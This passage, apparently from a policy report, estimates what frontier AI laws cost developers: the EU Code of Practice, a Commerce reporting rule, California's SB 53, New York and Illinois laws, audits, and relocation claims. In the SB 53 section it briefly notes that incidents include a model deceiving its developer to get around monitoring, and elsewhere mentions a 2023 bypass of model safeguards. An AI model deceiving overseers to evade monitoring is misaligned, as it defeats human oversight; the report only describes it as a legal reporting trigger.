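The memo's estimate also covers only one round of work. Under the Code, providers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, based on a new risk assessment that can reuse whatever is still valid. Two updates that each repeated half of the internal evaluation would add €644,000 to the compliance cost for a 10^26 model, bringing it to about €2.1 million.

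Two exceptions to outside evaluation lower the cost for some models. A provider can skip it if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed the full process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must not create a materially different danger. A provider can also skip outside evaluation if it searches early, for instance with a 20-day public call, and finds no qualified evaluator. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* criticises both exceptions as ways around the requirement. Because of them, a cost estimate would multiply the cost of an outside evaluation by the number of genuinely more capable releases, which is smaller than the total number of releases.

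Providers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The shortest deadline is for disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A single report costs little. Most of the money goes on a system that can detect an incident and alert the right people within two days. A company that already must meet the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois will have built most of this system.

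**Security** is probably the largest direct cost that nobody has estimated. The company must protect its models against groups outside government and against its own staff. The Code defines the outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The measures it lists include encrypting the model's parameters, keeping a register of every copy, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and using a security team to respond to alerts. Five security specialists at Larkspur's figure of $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year, more than the memo's highest total for a model.

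How much security spending counts as a cost of the law depends on what the developer would have spent without it. A developer that has spent $400 million on a model has good reason to guard it anyway. The share caused by the law will be largest at companies with weak security, and outsiders cannot easily tell which companies those are. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

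### Existing practice and the number of models

The Code's effect on spending also depends on what developers were already doing. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting and wanted stronger rules, complains that the frameworks and model reports "effectively formalise existing industry practices" at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Prović also compares the framework to developers' existing safety policies, but notes that the Code is more specific, for example on setting risk thresholds in advance. For these three companies, the extra cost of the framework therefore comes mostly from adapting the policies they already had.

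The baseline will be lower elsewhere. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists much smaller companies, such as Pleias, LINAGORA and Black Forest Labs, as signatories alongside large developers. Their signatures are weak evidence that the transparency and copyright chapters are affordable, because a company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act. ALLAI expects non-signatories to need gap analyses, independent evaluations and more documentation. Nobody seems to have measured the difference in cost between signing and not signing. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, might one day provide a comparison.

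Separating per-company costs from per-model costs lowers the total for a developer with several models. For four models at 10^25 FLOP, the memo's method gives four times €981,281, or €3.9 million. Counting the €360,000 once and the evaluations four times gives €2.8 million, or about €711,000 per model. However, the €30,000 for documentation recurs for each model, which would add €90,000 back.

At the same prices, the whole industry would spend roughly €5 million to €21 million a year. This assumes that each of the 5 to 15 providers the drafters had in mind for the safety chapter releases one model a year, at the memo's totals for 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Even several times that amount, to allow for security and repeat assessments, would be a small fraction of the €31 billion calculated over five years for different duties.

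### Smaller providers

The Code reduces some of the work for smaller companies. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) lets them write less detailed model reports, put one board member in charge of risk oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. Some may also be exempt from certain reporting commitments. The copyright chapter calls for measures proportionate to a provider's size.

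Small companies get no special terms on security, although any company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Security is therefore likely to take a larger share of a small company's compliance budget than of a large one's.

The easier terms in the safety chapter also extend to "small mid-caps", which Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* describes as companies with up to 750 people and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. A company that size could still afford to train a model with systemic risk, because a start-up can raise hundreds of millions from investors before it earns much. For a start-up with €10 million in revenue, the memo's €981,281 would be almost 10% of revenue and 0.4% of the memo's investment figure. The share of revenue better indicates whether the company can keep paying once the investors' money runs out.

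### Official figures since 2023

No official estimate of the cost of the general-purpose duties appears to be available. The Commission published savings estimates with its Digital Omnibus proposal in November 2025. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler technical documentation for smaller companies should save at least €225 million a year. That figure can't show what compliance costs a developer, because it is the total that many companies would save from changing the rules. The reliefs that Wired-Gov mentions, on technical documentation and quality management, mainly concern high-risk systems.

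The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

Even if companies published their spending from the Code's first year, it would be a poor guide to the cost of compliance. According to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission informally allowed signatories a year in which the AI Office would treat incomplete compliance as good faith. Companies could therefore put off some of the work until August 2026, when enforcement began. Accounts for 2027 should be more informative because they will include a full year of enforcement and the deadline for older models. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules the official evaluation of the AI Act for 2029.

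## Building an estimate from the text of a US law

California, New York and Illinois appear to have published no estimate of what their frontier laws will cost developers. Applying the standard cost model to the duties in a statute can still produce one. The hardest part is estimating the hours each duty will take. Two precedents offer some guidance: a federal agency's estimate for a reporting rule, and a set of estimates that a policy analyst obtained from language models.

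### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies report to it every quarter on their most advanced models. The rule would have applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. After each notification the Bureau would have sent questions about security, ownership of the model's parameters and the results of adversarial tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

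The notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimates a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents but gives no dollar figure. At the $200 an hour that Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, pays its staff, the rule would have cost the whole industry $1 million a year.

The number of hours per company is less certain. The notice says that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and dividing the total by 15 gives 333 hours each. But companies that had answered a mandatory survey in January 2024 would have had to report only changes, and the notice doesn't say whether they count as new respondents. If only five companies were new, each would have spent 1,000 hours.

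Trade groups objected mainly to the frequency of the reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted them once a year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for one or two a year and 60 days to answer questions. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that both groups also considered 5,000 hours far too low, but it quotes no alternative figure from them.

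He does quote an estimate from Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected the rule to cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Spread over the official 333 hours, that is $1,700 to $2,450 an hour, more than most lawyers charge. At $200 an hour, it would pay for 2,850 to 4,080 hours, about nine to twelve times the official figure. Without a list of tasks, readers can't tell whether Wan assumed a higher hourly rate or more hours.

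The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. The 5,000-hour figure is therefore still a forecast that nobody has checked against real quarterly reports.

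### Hours from language models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need to comply. He did this for the Commerce rule and two parts of California's privacy regulations, all of which have official estimates.

| Rule | Official hours per company, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
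|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule | 333, if 15 companies share the total | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 (Claude), 480–730 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are systematically too low. His results support this for the California rules if Claude and Grok are right, but not if ChatGPT is. For the Commerce rule, one answer is below the official figure, one is 14% above it and one is more than three times as high.

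He is right that official estimates are often poor. He notes that in a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, the Government Accountability Office found that 76 had no dollar figure. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. But the errors go in both directions, which suggests carelessness more than a consistent bias.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) applied a similar method to the RAISE Act, which had no official estimate for comparison. Its estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000 in the first year and $56,000 to $320,000 in each later year. The draft of the act it used still required yearly outside audits.

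A published Claude conversation, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, shows how a language model makes such an estimate. The conversation may be Rinehart's, since its range for later years also ends at 1,600 hours. It splits the bill's duties into eight groups and estimates the hours for each, such as 400 to 600 for writing the safety protocol and 100 to 150 for incident reporting. These items add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours in the first year and 800 to 1,115 in later years. The totals printed at the top are higher, at 2,100 to 2,800 and 1,200 to 1,600, so anyone who copied only those would overstate the work in later years by almost half.

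The estimate in the conversation includes 300 to 400 hours for dealing with an auditor but leaves out the auditor's fee. It also includes hours for writing procedures and recording results, but none for running safety tests.

Estimates like these are useful as a checklist, because a reader can question each item and may find a duty that a human estimator forgot. They are weak evidence of the total cost, because a language model has no payroll records from a company that has complied. The spread between three models' estimates also doesn't measure how far all three might be from the true cost.

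### A worked example for SB 53

The following estimate for SB 53 is an illustration. The duties come from the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, but the hours are assumptions that a reader should feel free to change. It makes five choices:

- Larkspur is a large frontier developer with $4 billion in revenue, and for now only California's law applies to it.
- In the low case it already publishes a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, so the hours cover only what the law adds. In the high case it has neither.
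- It releases one new frontier model a year. In the high case it also releases two substantially modified versions, each of which needs its own report.
- The low wage is $100 an hour, close to the official rates that Rinehart cites for lawyers ($100.61) and software developers ($91.14) in California. The high wage is Larkspur's $200.
- The estimate leaves out outside lawyers, software, penalties and the cost of the safety work itself.

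| Duty | What the hours assume | First year, low–high | Later years, low–high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Revising an existing policy, or writing one on all ten required topics; then a yearly review | 300–1,500 | 80–400 |
| Transparency reports | One report at 60 hours, or three at 200 | 60–600 | 60–600 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Four a year, at 20 or 80 hours each | 80–320 | 80–320 |
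| Incident reporting | A procedure and trained staff; no reports, or two at 100 hours each | 80–600 | 20–300 |
| Whistleblower channel | Anonymous reporting, notices to staff, monthly replies, quarterly reports to directors | 80–400 | 40–200 |
| Redactions, records and legal checks | Justifying redactions, keeping the full text for five years, checking public statements | 60–300 | 40–200 |
| Total hours | | 660–3,720 | 320–2,020 |
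| Total cost | $100 an hour (low), $200 (high) | $66,000–$744,000 | $32,000–$404,000 |

The first-year cost is between 0.002% and 0.019% of Larkspur's revenue. For a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, the same amounts would be 0.013% to 0.15% of revenue. These costs would be negligible for the largest developers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $744,000 in about ten minutes.

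The high figure is eleven times the low one, mostly because the hours differ by a factor of 5.6, while the wage differs by a factor of two. Larkspur would pay $132,000 with the low hours and the high wage. The first thing to find out about a real company is therefore its existing practice.

Several details of the statute limit costs in the low case. A developer can put the transparency report in a longer document that it already publishes, such as a system card. It can propose a different schedule for the summaries of internal risks if every three months is too often. Most of the incidents it must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a typical year may have none. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even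 if nobody is hurt, so the high case includes two reports.

The 24-hour deadline affects cost more than the 15-day one. It applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police. A company can write a report in 15 days with its ordinary staff, but it needs somebody on call at weekends to meet a 24-hour deadline. The high case includes 400 hours for setting this up and 200 for the reports.

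The largest omission is the safety work. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their framework, and writing it may cost the least. The statute does not set how many tests a developer must run, so the cost depends on what the developer promises. Developers also have a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their promises. If the law made a newcomer run evaluations it would otherwise have skipped, they would add about $700,000 at The Future Society's price for a 10^26 model, nearly doubling the high figure.

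Hours may fall over time as companies use AI for some of the drafting, though managers would still have to decide which risks to accept. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI progress will make certain compliance tasks cheaper, but accepts that rules can still be costly. If AI halved the hours for the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries, the high estimate for the first year would fall by a third, to 2,510 hours.

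### Which models count

The example assumes that Larkspur's models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but many leading models may have taken less. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

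Before using that figure, an estimator has to check that Anthropic counts compute the same way the law does. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in its first run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore above the threshold, though neither stage exceeds it alone. Anthropic's count also includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The two counts seem to match, but the statute does not specify how to treat compute spent on a large model whose outputs help train a smaller one.

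A company with one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, and if it is large it needs the framework, the incident procedure and the whistleblower channel whatever the size of its other models. Having those other models below the threshold reduces only the number of transparency reports. If Larkspur released six models a year and only one was above the threshold, it would write one report instead of six and save 300 to 1,000 hours, worth $30,000 to $200,000. A company that had never started to train a model above the threshold would have no duties. The number of companies with at least one such model therefore affects an industry total much more than the number of models does.

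The threshold may also change. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company had been proposing 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He argued that a limit of 10^26 could miss some capable models, and expected a lower one to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. An estimate for SB 53 should therefore give the cost of each additional report and each additional developer, so that readers can adjust it if the legislature changes the law.

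### Three states, one set of documents

Larkspur will rarely be subject to California's law alone. The three state laws share most of their text, so a company can write one framework and publish it for all three.

Some work does not carry over. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). It also has stronger rules on internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

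Suppose that each extra state adds 10% to the hours for the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries, and 50% to the hours for everything else. In the high case, adding two states to California would raise Larkspur's first-year work from 3,720 hours to 5,504, or from $744,000 to $1.1 million. Multiplying the California figure by three would give $2.2 million, twice as much. The 50% is probably too high, because a company needs only one system that can meet a 72-hour deadline.

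Because the laws overlap, the Illinois law without its audit would add only 892 hours, or about $178,000, with California's law already in place. Repealing California's law would save a similar amount, since the other two states would still require most of the documents. A single national law with the same duties as California's would save Larkspur only the 1,784 hours that the other two states add, worth about $357,000.

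A national law might not save even that much. According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York let developers follow a federal standard instead of state rules only for incident reporting. Only Illinois would also accept a federal framework and a federal audit. Unless Congress overrode the state laws, Larkspur would still have to produce the other documents that California and New York require.

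### The price of an audit

If a law requires an outside audit, the audit can add more to the estimate than all the paperwork. No developer or auditor seems to have published a fee for one, so this part of the estimate has to start from the work that the Illinois law describes.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must check that the developer complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

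Law firms describe the audit's scope differently, and the scope affects the price. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations", which could mean testing the models. Skadden's description suggests a review of documents and controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* suggests the same, calling it a "compliance audit".

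Four auditors working for six weeks could probably review the documents and controls. Their 120 days of work would cost $360,000 at the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for an outside expert. Eight people working for 12 weeks, some of them testing models, would cost $1.44 million. Larkspur's own staff would also spend 300 to 400 hours on the audit, if the Claude conversation about the RAISE Act is a fair guide. The total is $390,000 in the low case and $1.52 million in the high case. The $800,000 assumed for Larkspur's auditor in earlier examples is within this range. Real fees could be higher at first, because few people have the required expertise and several developers will need them at once.

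| Duties, as if all began in the same year | Low | High | Share of Larkspur's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone | $66,000 | $744,000 | 0.002–0.019% |
| All three states, without the audit | $97,000 | $1.10 million | 0.002–0.028% |
| All three states, with the audit | $487,000 | $2.62 million | 0.012–0.066% |

In the low case, the audit makes up 80% of the total. These figures exclude the fees that New York and Illinois charge to pay for their regulators.

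For some companies, part of the audit may soon belong in the baseline. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If they keep these auditors until 2028, and the auditors already do most of what Illinois requires, the state's law will add little to their costs. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment, and the auditors may check different things, so the safest course is to show the cost of the Illinois audit both with and without a deduction for the voluntary one. Larkspur made no such commitment, so its estimate should include no deduction.

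### Federal bills and the budget office

Congress may also require audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that differ by state.

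OpenAI supports the bill's third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is some evidence that a company of its size can afford them, but not that a smaller one can. The bill's progress is uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

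The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of federal bills, does not appear to have published an estimate for the FRONTIER Act. It normally prepares one after a full committee approves a bill. Like California's fiscal analyses, a CBO estimate mainly covers the government's own budget, but it also has a section on private costs. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires the CBO to state whether a bill's duties would cost the private sector more than a threshold in any of the first five years. The threshold was $100 million in 1996 and is now a little over $200 million after adjustment for inflation.

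A frontier law would probably cost far less than the 1995 Act's threshold of $200 million in a year. Almost 80 companies would have to pay Larkspur's highest figure, $2.62 million, to reach that total. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its own thresholds, though it expected that number to grow. The 1995 Act also excludes whatever companies would spend anyway to obey existing state laws, so the three state laws would reduce the CBO's figure further. If the CBO found that the FRONTIER Act's cost was "below the threshold", the cost could still be $5 million or $150 million.

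## Testing claims about relocation, delay and lost innovation

The estimates for the US state laws cover staff time, auditors and fees. Opponents of these laws worry more about indirect costs from companies leaving, models coming out late or never, and research that nobody starts. These losses could be many times larger than the cost of the paperwork, but hardly anyone has measured them, and most public claims about them include no figure.

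### How indirect costs could exceed the paperwork

For Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, the highest estimate for a year of duties in all three states was $2.62 million, including an audit. A new model earns the company $8 million a week, so a launch delay of just over two days would cost as much. Some customers would buy later, though. If Larkspur recovered three quarters of the lost profit this way, the delay would have to last about nine days to match the cost of compliance.

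Vague duties can be expensive even for a company that tries to obey them. The early August 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have required safety protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the only guidance on this phrase was that it did not mean certainty. The penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or up to $40 million for Larkspur's $400 million model. If Larkspur saw a 5% chance that a court would find its precautions inadequate and impose the maximum, the expected penalty would be $2 million, not far below its highest compliance estimate. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the same 5% chance would mean an expected penalty of $50,000.

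Unclear thresholds can also change what companies build. A developer that doesn't know whether salaries and earlier training runs count towards a $100 million threshold might pay for legal advice, or might train a smaller model to stay below it, which nobody outside the company would notice.

Other losses would fall on companies that the law does not cover. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because they can't afford to train their own. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the fear that liability for other people's misuse would discourage Meta from releasing such models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time (House Science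 Committee Democrats, 2024). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom CalChamber quotes, expected the restrictions to be a "death knell" for academic AI.

If 1,000 start-ups each had to pay $100,000 more a year for a commercial model, they would lose a total of $100 million a year, and none of it would appear in a covered developer's accounts. The loss to society would be smaller, because the sellers would receive much of that money.

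Fixed costs are also harder for small firms to bear. Andreessen Horowitz points out that large companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups depend on expensive outside counsel. This difference matters only if the law covers start-ups. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers lost innovation a bigger concern where many small firms face lawsuits, as in health care, than where a few developers receive large, stable investments.

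### The Encina study

*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a six-page presentation on SB 1047 by Encina Advisors for the California Chamber of Commerce, makes the most ambitious claim about relocation. It concludes that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industries would close or move away, but on the same page calls the potential loss difficult to quantify. It does not estimate how many companies would leave, when, or what their departure would cost. Its figures cover the size of California's AI industry and some much larger totals that include it.

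| Encina's figure | What it measures | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages | Research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, apart from nanotechnology and biotechnology | OpenAI and Anthropic are in this category, but so are thousands of workplaces that have nothing to do with frontier models |
| $1.86 billion in state income tax | What those workers would pay if all of them filed as single people | California would lose it only if every one of them left or stopped working |
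| Capital gains tax up from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase" | Tax on gains from all investments | The increase is about 132%, and AI's share is unknown |
| 91.1% of global AI funding for 32 California companies | Probably their share of the money raised by 50 companies on a Forbes list | Encina elsewhere gives Bay Area start-ups 52.6% of global AI funding in 2023 |
| 59% and 15.31% of US job postings in AI | Bay Area companies in one dataset, all of California in another | Encina does not explain the difference |

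The 32% error makes Encina's own case look weaker, so it is probably a slip and not a distortion. The more serious problem is that nothing connects the figures to the conclusion. A relocation estimate needs some model of how companies would respond, and even a simple one would do:

Yearly tax loss = jobs at covered companies × share that leave because of the law × tax per job

Encina's figures imply about $16,700 in income tax per job. If the developers covered by the bill employed 15,000 people in California and moved 10% of those jobs out of the state, California would lose about $25 million a year. That is little more than 1% of the $1.86 billion, but two and a half to five times what the state expected to spend each year overseeing developers under SB 1047. A much smaller exodus than Encina predicted would therefore matter, if anyone could show that it was likely. The Legislative Analyst's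 Office, reviewing a stricter proposal in 2026, called the tax effects of such moves uncertain.

Encina expected companies to leave for two reasons. The first was that start-ups could not be sure the thresholds excluded them, a claim it based on an interview with a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. The second was that growth in computing power would bring many more models under the bill. This overlooks the $100 million cost threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size can fall below that threshold and no longer be covered.

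The other reason was liability. Researchers had found a way in 2023 to bypass the safeguards of many models, so Encina doubted that a developer could honestly affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. That was a serious objection to the bill as it stood on 12 August 2024. A week later, amendments removed the perjury provision and required "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. Encina's prediction was therefore about a version of the bill that the legislature did not pass.

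### What developers and investors wrote about SB 1047

Several companies wrote to Wiener or Governor Newsom that summer. OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic (2024) sent their letters on 21 August, after the main amendments. Meta had written in June, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes parts of its letter.

| Company | Claim about SB 1047 | Figure for the cost | What the company stood to gain |
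|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state | None | No state law to obey while Congress debated federal rules |
| Meta | It would set "unrealistic obligations" for open-source providers and demand tests for which no benchmarks exist | None in the quoted passages | Freedom to keep giving away models whose later use it can't control |
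| Andreessen Horowitz | It would cover start-ups and push development out of California | None for compliance | Lower costs for the nearly 100 AI developers in its funds |
| Anthropic | After the amendments, its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | None | Legal force for a kind of safety protocol that it already had and some rivals did not |

OpenAI mainly argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate risks to national security. It did not write that it would itself leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" in its letter. A federal law with the same duties would have cost OpenAI about as much, but companies could not have escaped it by moving to another state.

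Anthropic wrote that it was "not certain" of its judgement. It still objected to the short deadlines for reporting incidents, the identity checks on cloud customers and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It expected the burden to be manageable if officials applied the law with restraint. It also wrote that the amendments had greatly reduced its earlier worries about innovation, which is another reason not to apply predictions from before August to the final bill.

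Other letters were blunter. Local News Matters quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and a claim by more than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator that vague wording could "kill California tech". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce included figures in its letter to Newsom, but they concern AI's economic value and its use by small businesses. Like Encina's totals, they show how much is at stake but not how much of it the bill would have put at risk.

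Andreessen Horowitz offered the most evidence, and some of it fails on inspection:

- It wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. To support this, it pointed out that many had raised more than $100 million from investors. A company that raises $100 million rarely spends all of it on training one model.
- It counted at least three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In the bill, that threshold applied to fine-tuning, the further training of a model that the bill already covered. The three models were GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1, which their developers had trained from scratch. A model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26 FLOP.
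- It cited Tesla's and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's moves to Texas and Apple's new campus in North Carolina. The companies announced these plans in 2020 and 2021, years before the bill existed. They show that technology companies do move or expand elsewhere, but not that an AI safety law would make them do so.

Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener also disagreed about whether developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. The firm argued that they could, because a California law could not bind developers in other states. Wiener, answering OpenAI in a press release that Longterm Wiki reproduces, said the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. If he was right, a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would have paid for the move and saved nothing on compliance unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Anyone estimating relocation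 costs has to settle this legal question before assuming that developers would leave.

### Meta, Apple and delayed releases in Europe

Much of the case that companies might relocate or withhold models rested on one decision by Meta. Lofgren wrote that her concern was "not entirely speculative" because Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. OpenAI quoted Lofgren's warning in its letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited it in its letter to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz also used the Meta example and added Apple, which had said it might delay AI features in the EU.

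That decision, which Meta made in July 2024, is weak evidence about frontier rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until more than a year later. A month before the decision, Meta had paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator objected. Privacy law was a more immediate obstacle, although Meta may also have been thinking ahead to the AI Act. Apple's reason was different. The news article that Andreessen Horowitz cites attributes Apple's decision to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat their competitors.

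Comparing the EU with neighbouring countries can help separate these causes. The UK has privacy rules close to the EU's but no AI Act. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but held it back from the EU, the UK and Switzerland until the following year. The AI Act can't have applied to the British or Swiss launch. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a company may treat Europe as one region and choose a single launch date based on the strictest law. Still, a delay that affects only the EU would be much better evidence that the AI Act was the cause than one that also affects its neighbours.

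The EU's strict product liability rules may also lead companies to hold back models in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that the rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. If companies hold back models in Europe in 2027, an estimator will have to work out whether they did so because of these rules, the AI Act or both.

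In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The same month, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Both statements are evidence that companies found the rules unclear, but not of what the rules cost. Many of the companies calling for a pause mainly use AI rather than train large models, so they had more to gain from a delay to the high-risk rules than to the duties for general-purpose models. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, but the general-purpose duties began on schedule.

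### SB 53 and the companies that supported it

The objections became narrower once California proposed SB 53, a lighter law that has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. Trade groups still objected to the quarterly risk summaries and the size of the fines. In the highest estimate for Larkspur, the summaries cost $64,000 a year. They may be unnecessary work, but that cost would hardly make a company leave the state.

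Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill as a formal version of existing practice and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. OpenAI did not support the bill, but after it passed, the company said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a cost figure. Their statements suggest that the extra work was small for them, but are little evidence of how much work a newcomer without a safety team would face.

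Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support SB 53. It welcomed the law's single standard for all covered models. A company that already pays for a safety programme benefits when its rivals have to pay for one too. This could explain why some large developers favour rules that investors in smaller ones oppose. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, while trade groups and a political network linked to Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

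SB 53 can give a large developer an advantage only over rivals that the law covers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue has no duty to write a framework, which makes it slightly cheaper to be small. The competitors most likely to suffer are other large developers with weaker safety programmes. Anyone who accuses a company of using regulation against start-ups therefore needs to show that the proposed thresholds would cover start-ups.

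### Would Anthropic's federal bill catch start-ups?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, has made that accusation several times. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He said this in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so any damage by then must have come from other state laws or from worry about future ones.

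A year later, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he repeated the warning on 30 November and argued that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily. His reported remarks include figures for the threshold but not for the cost.

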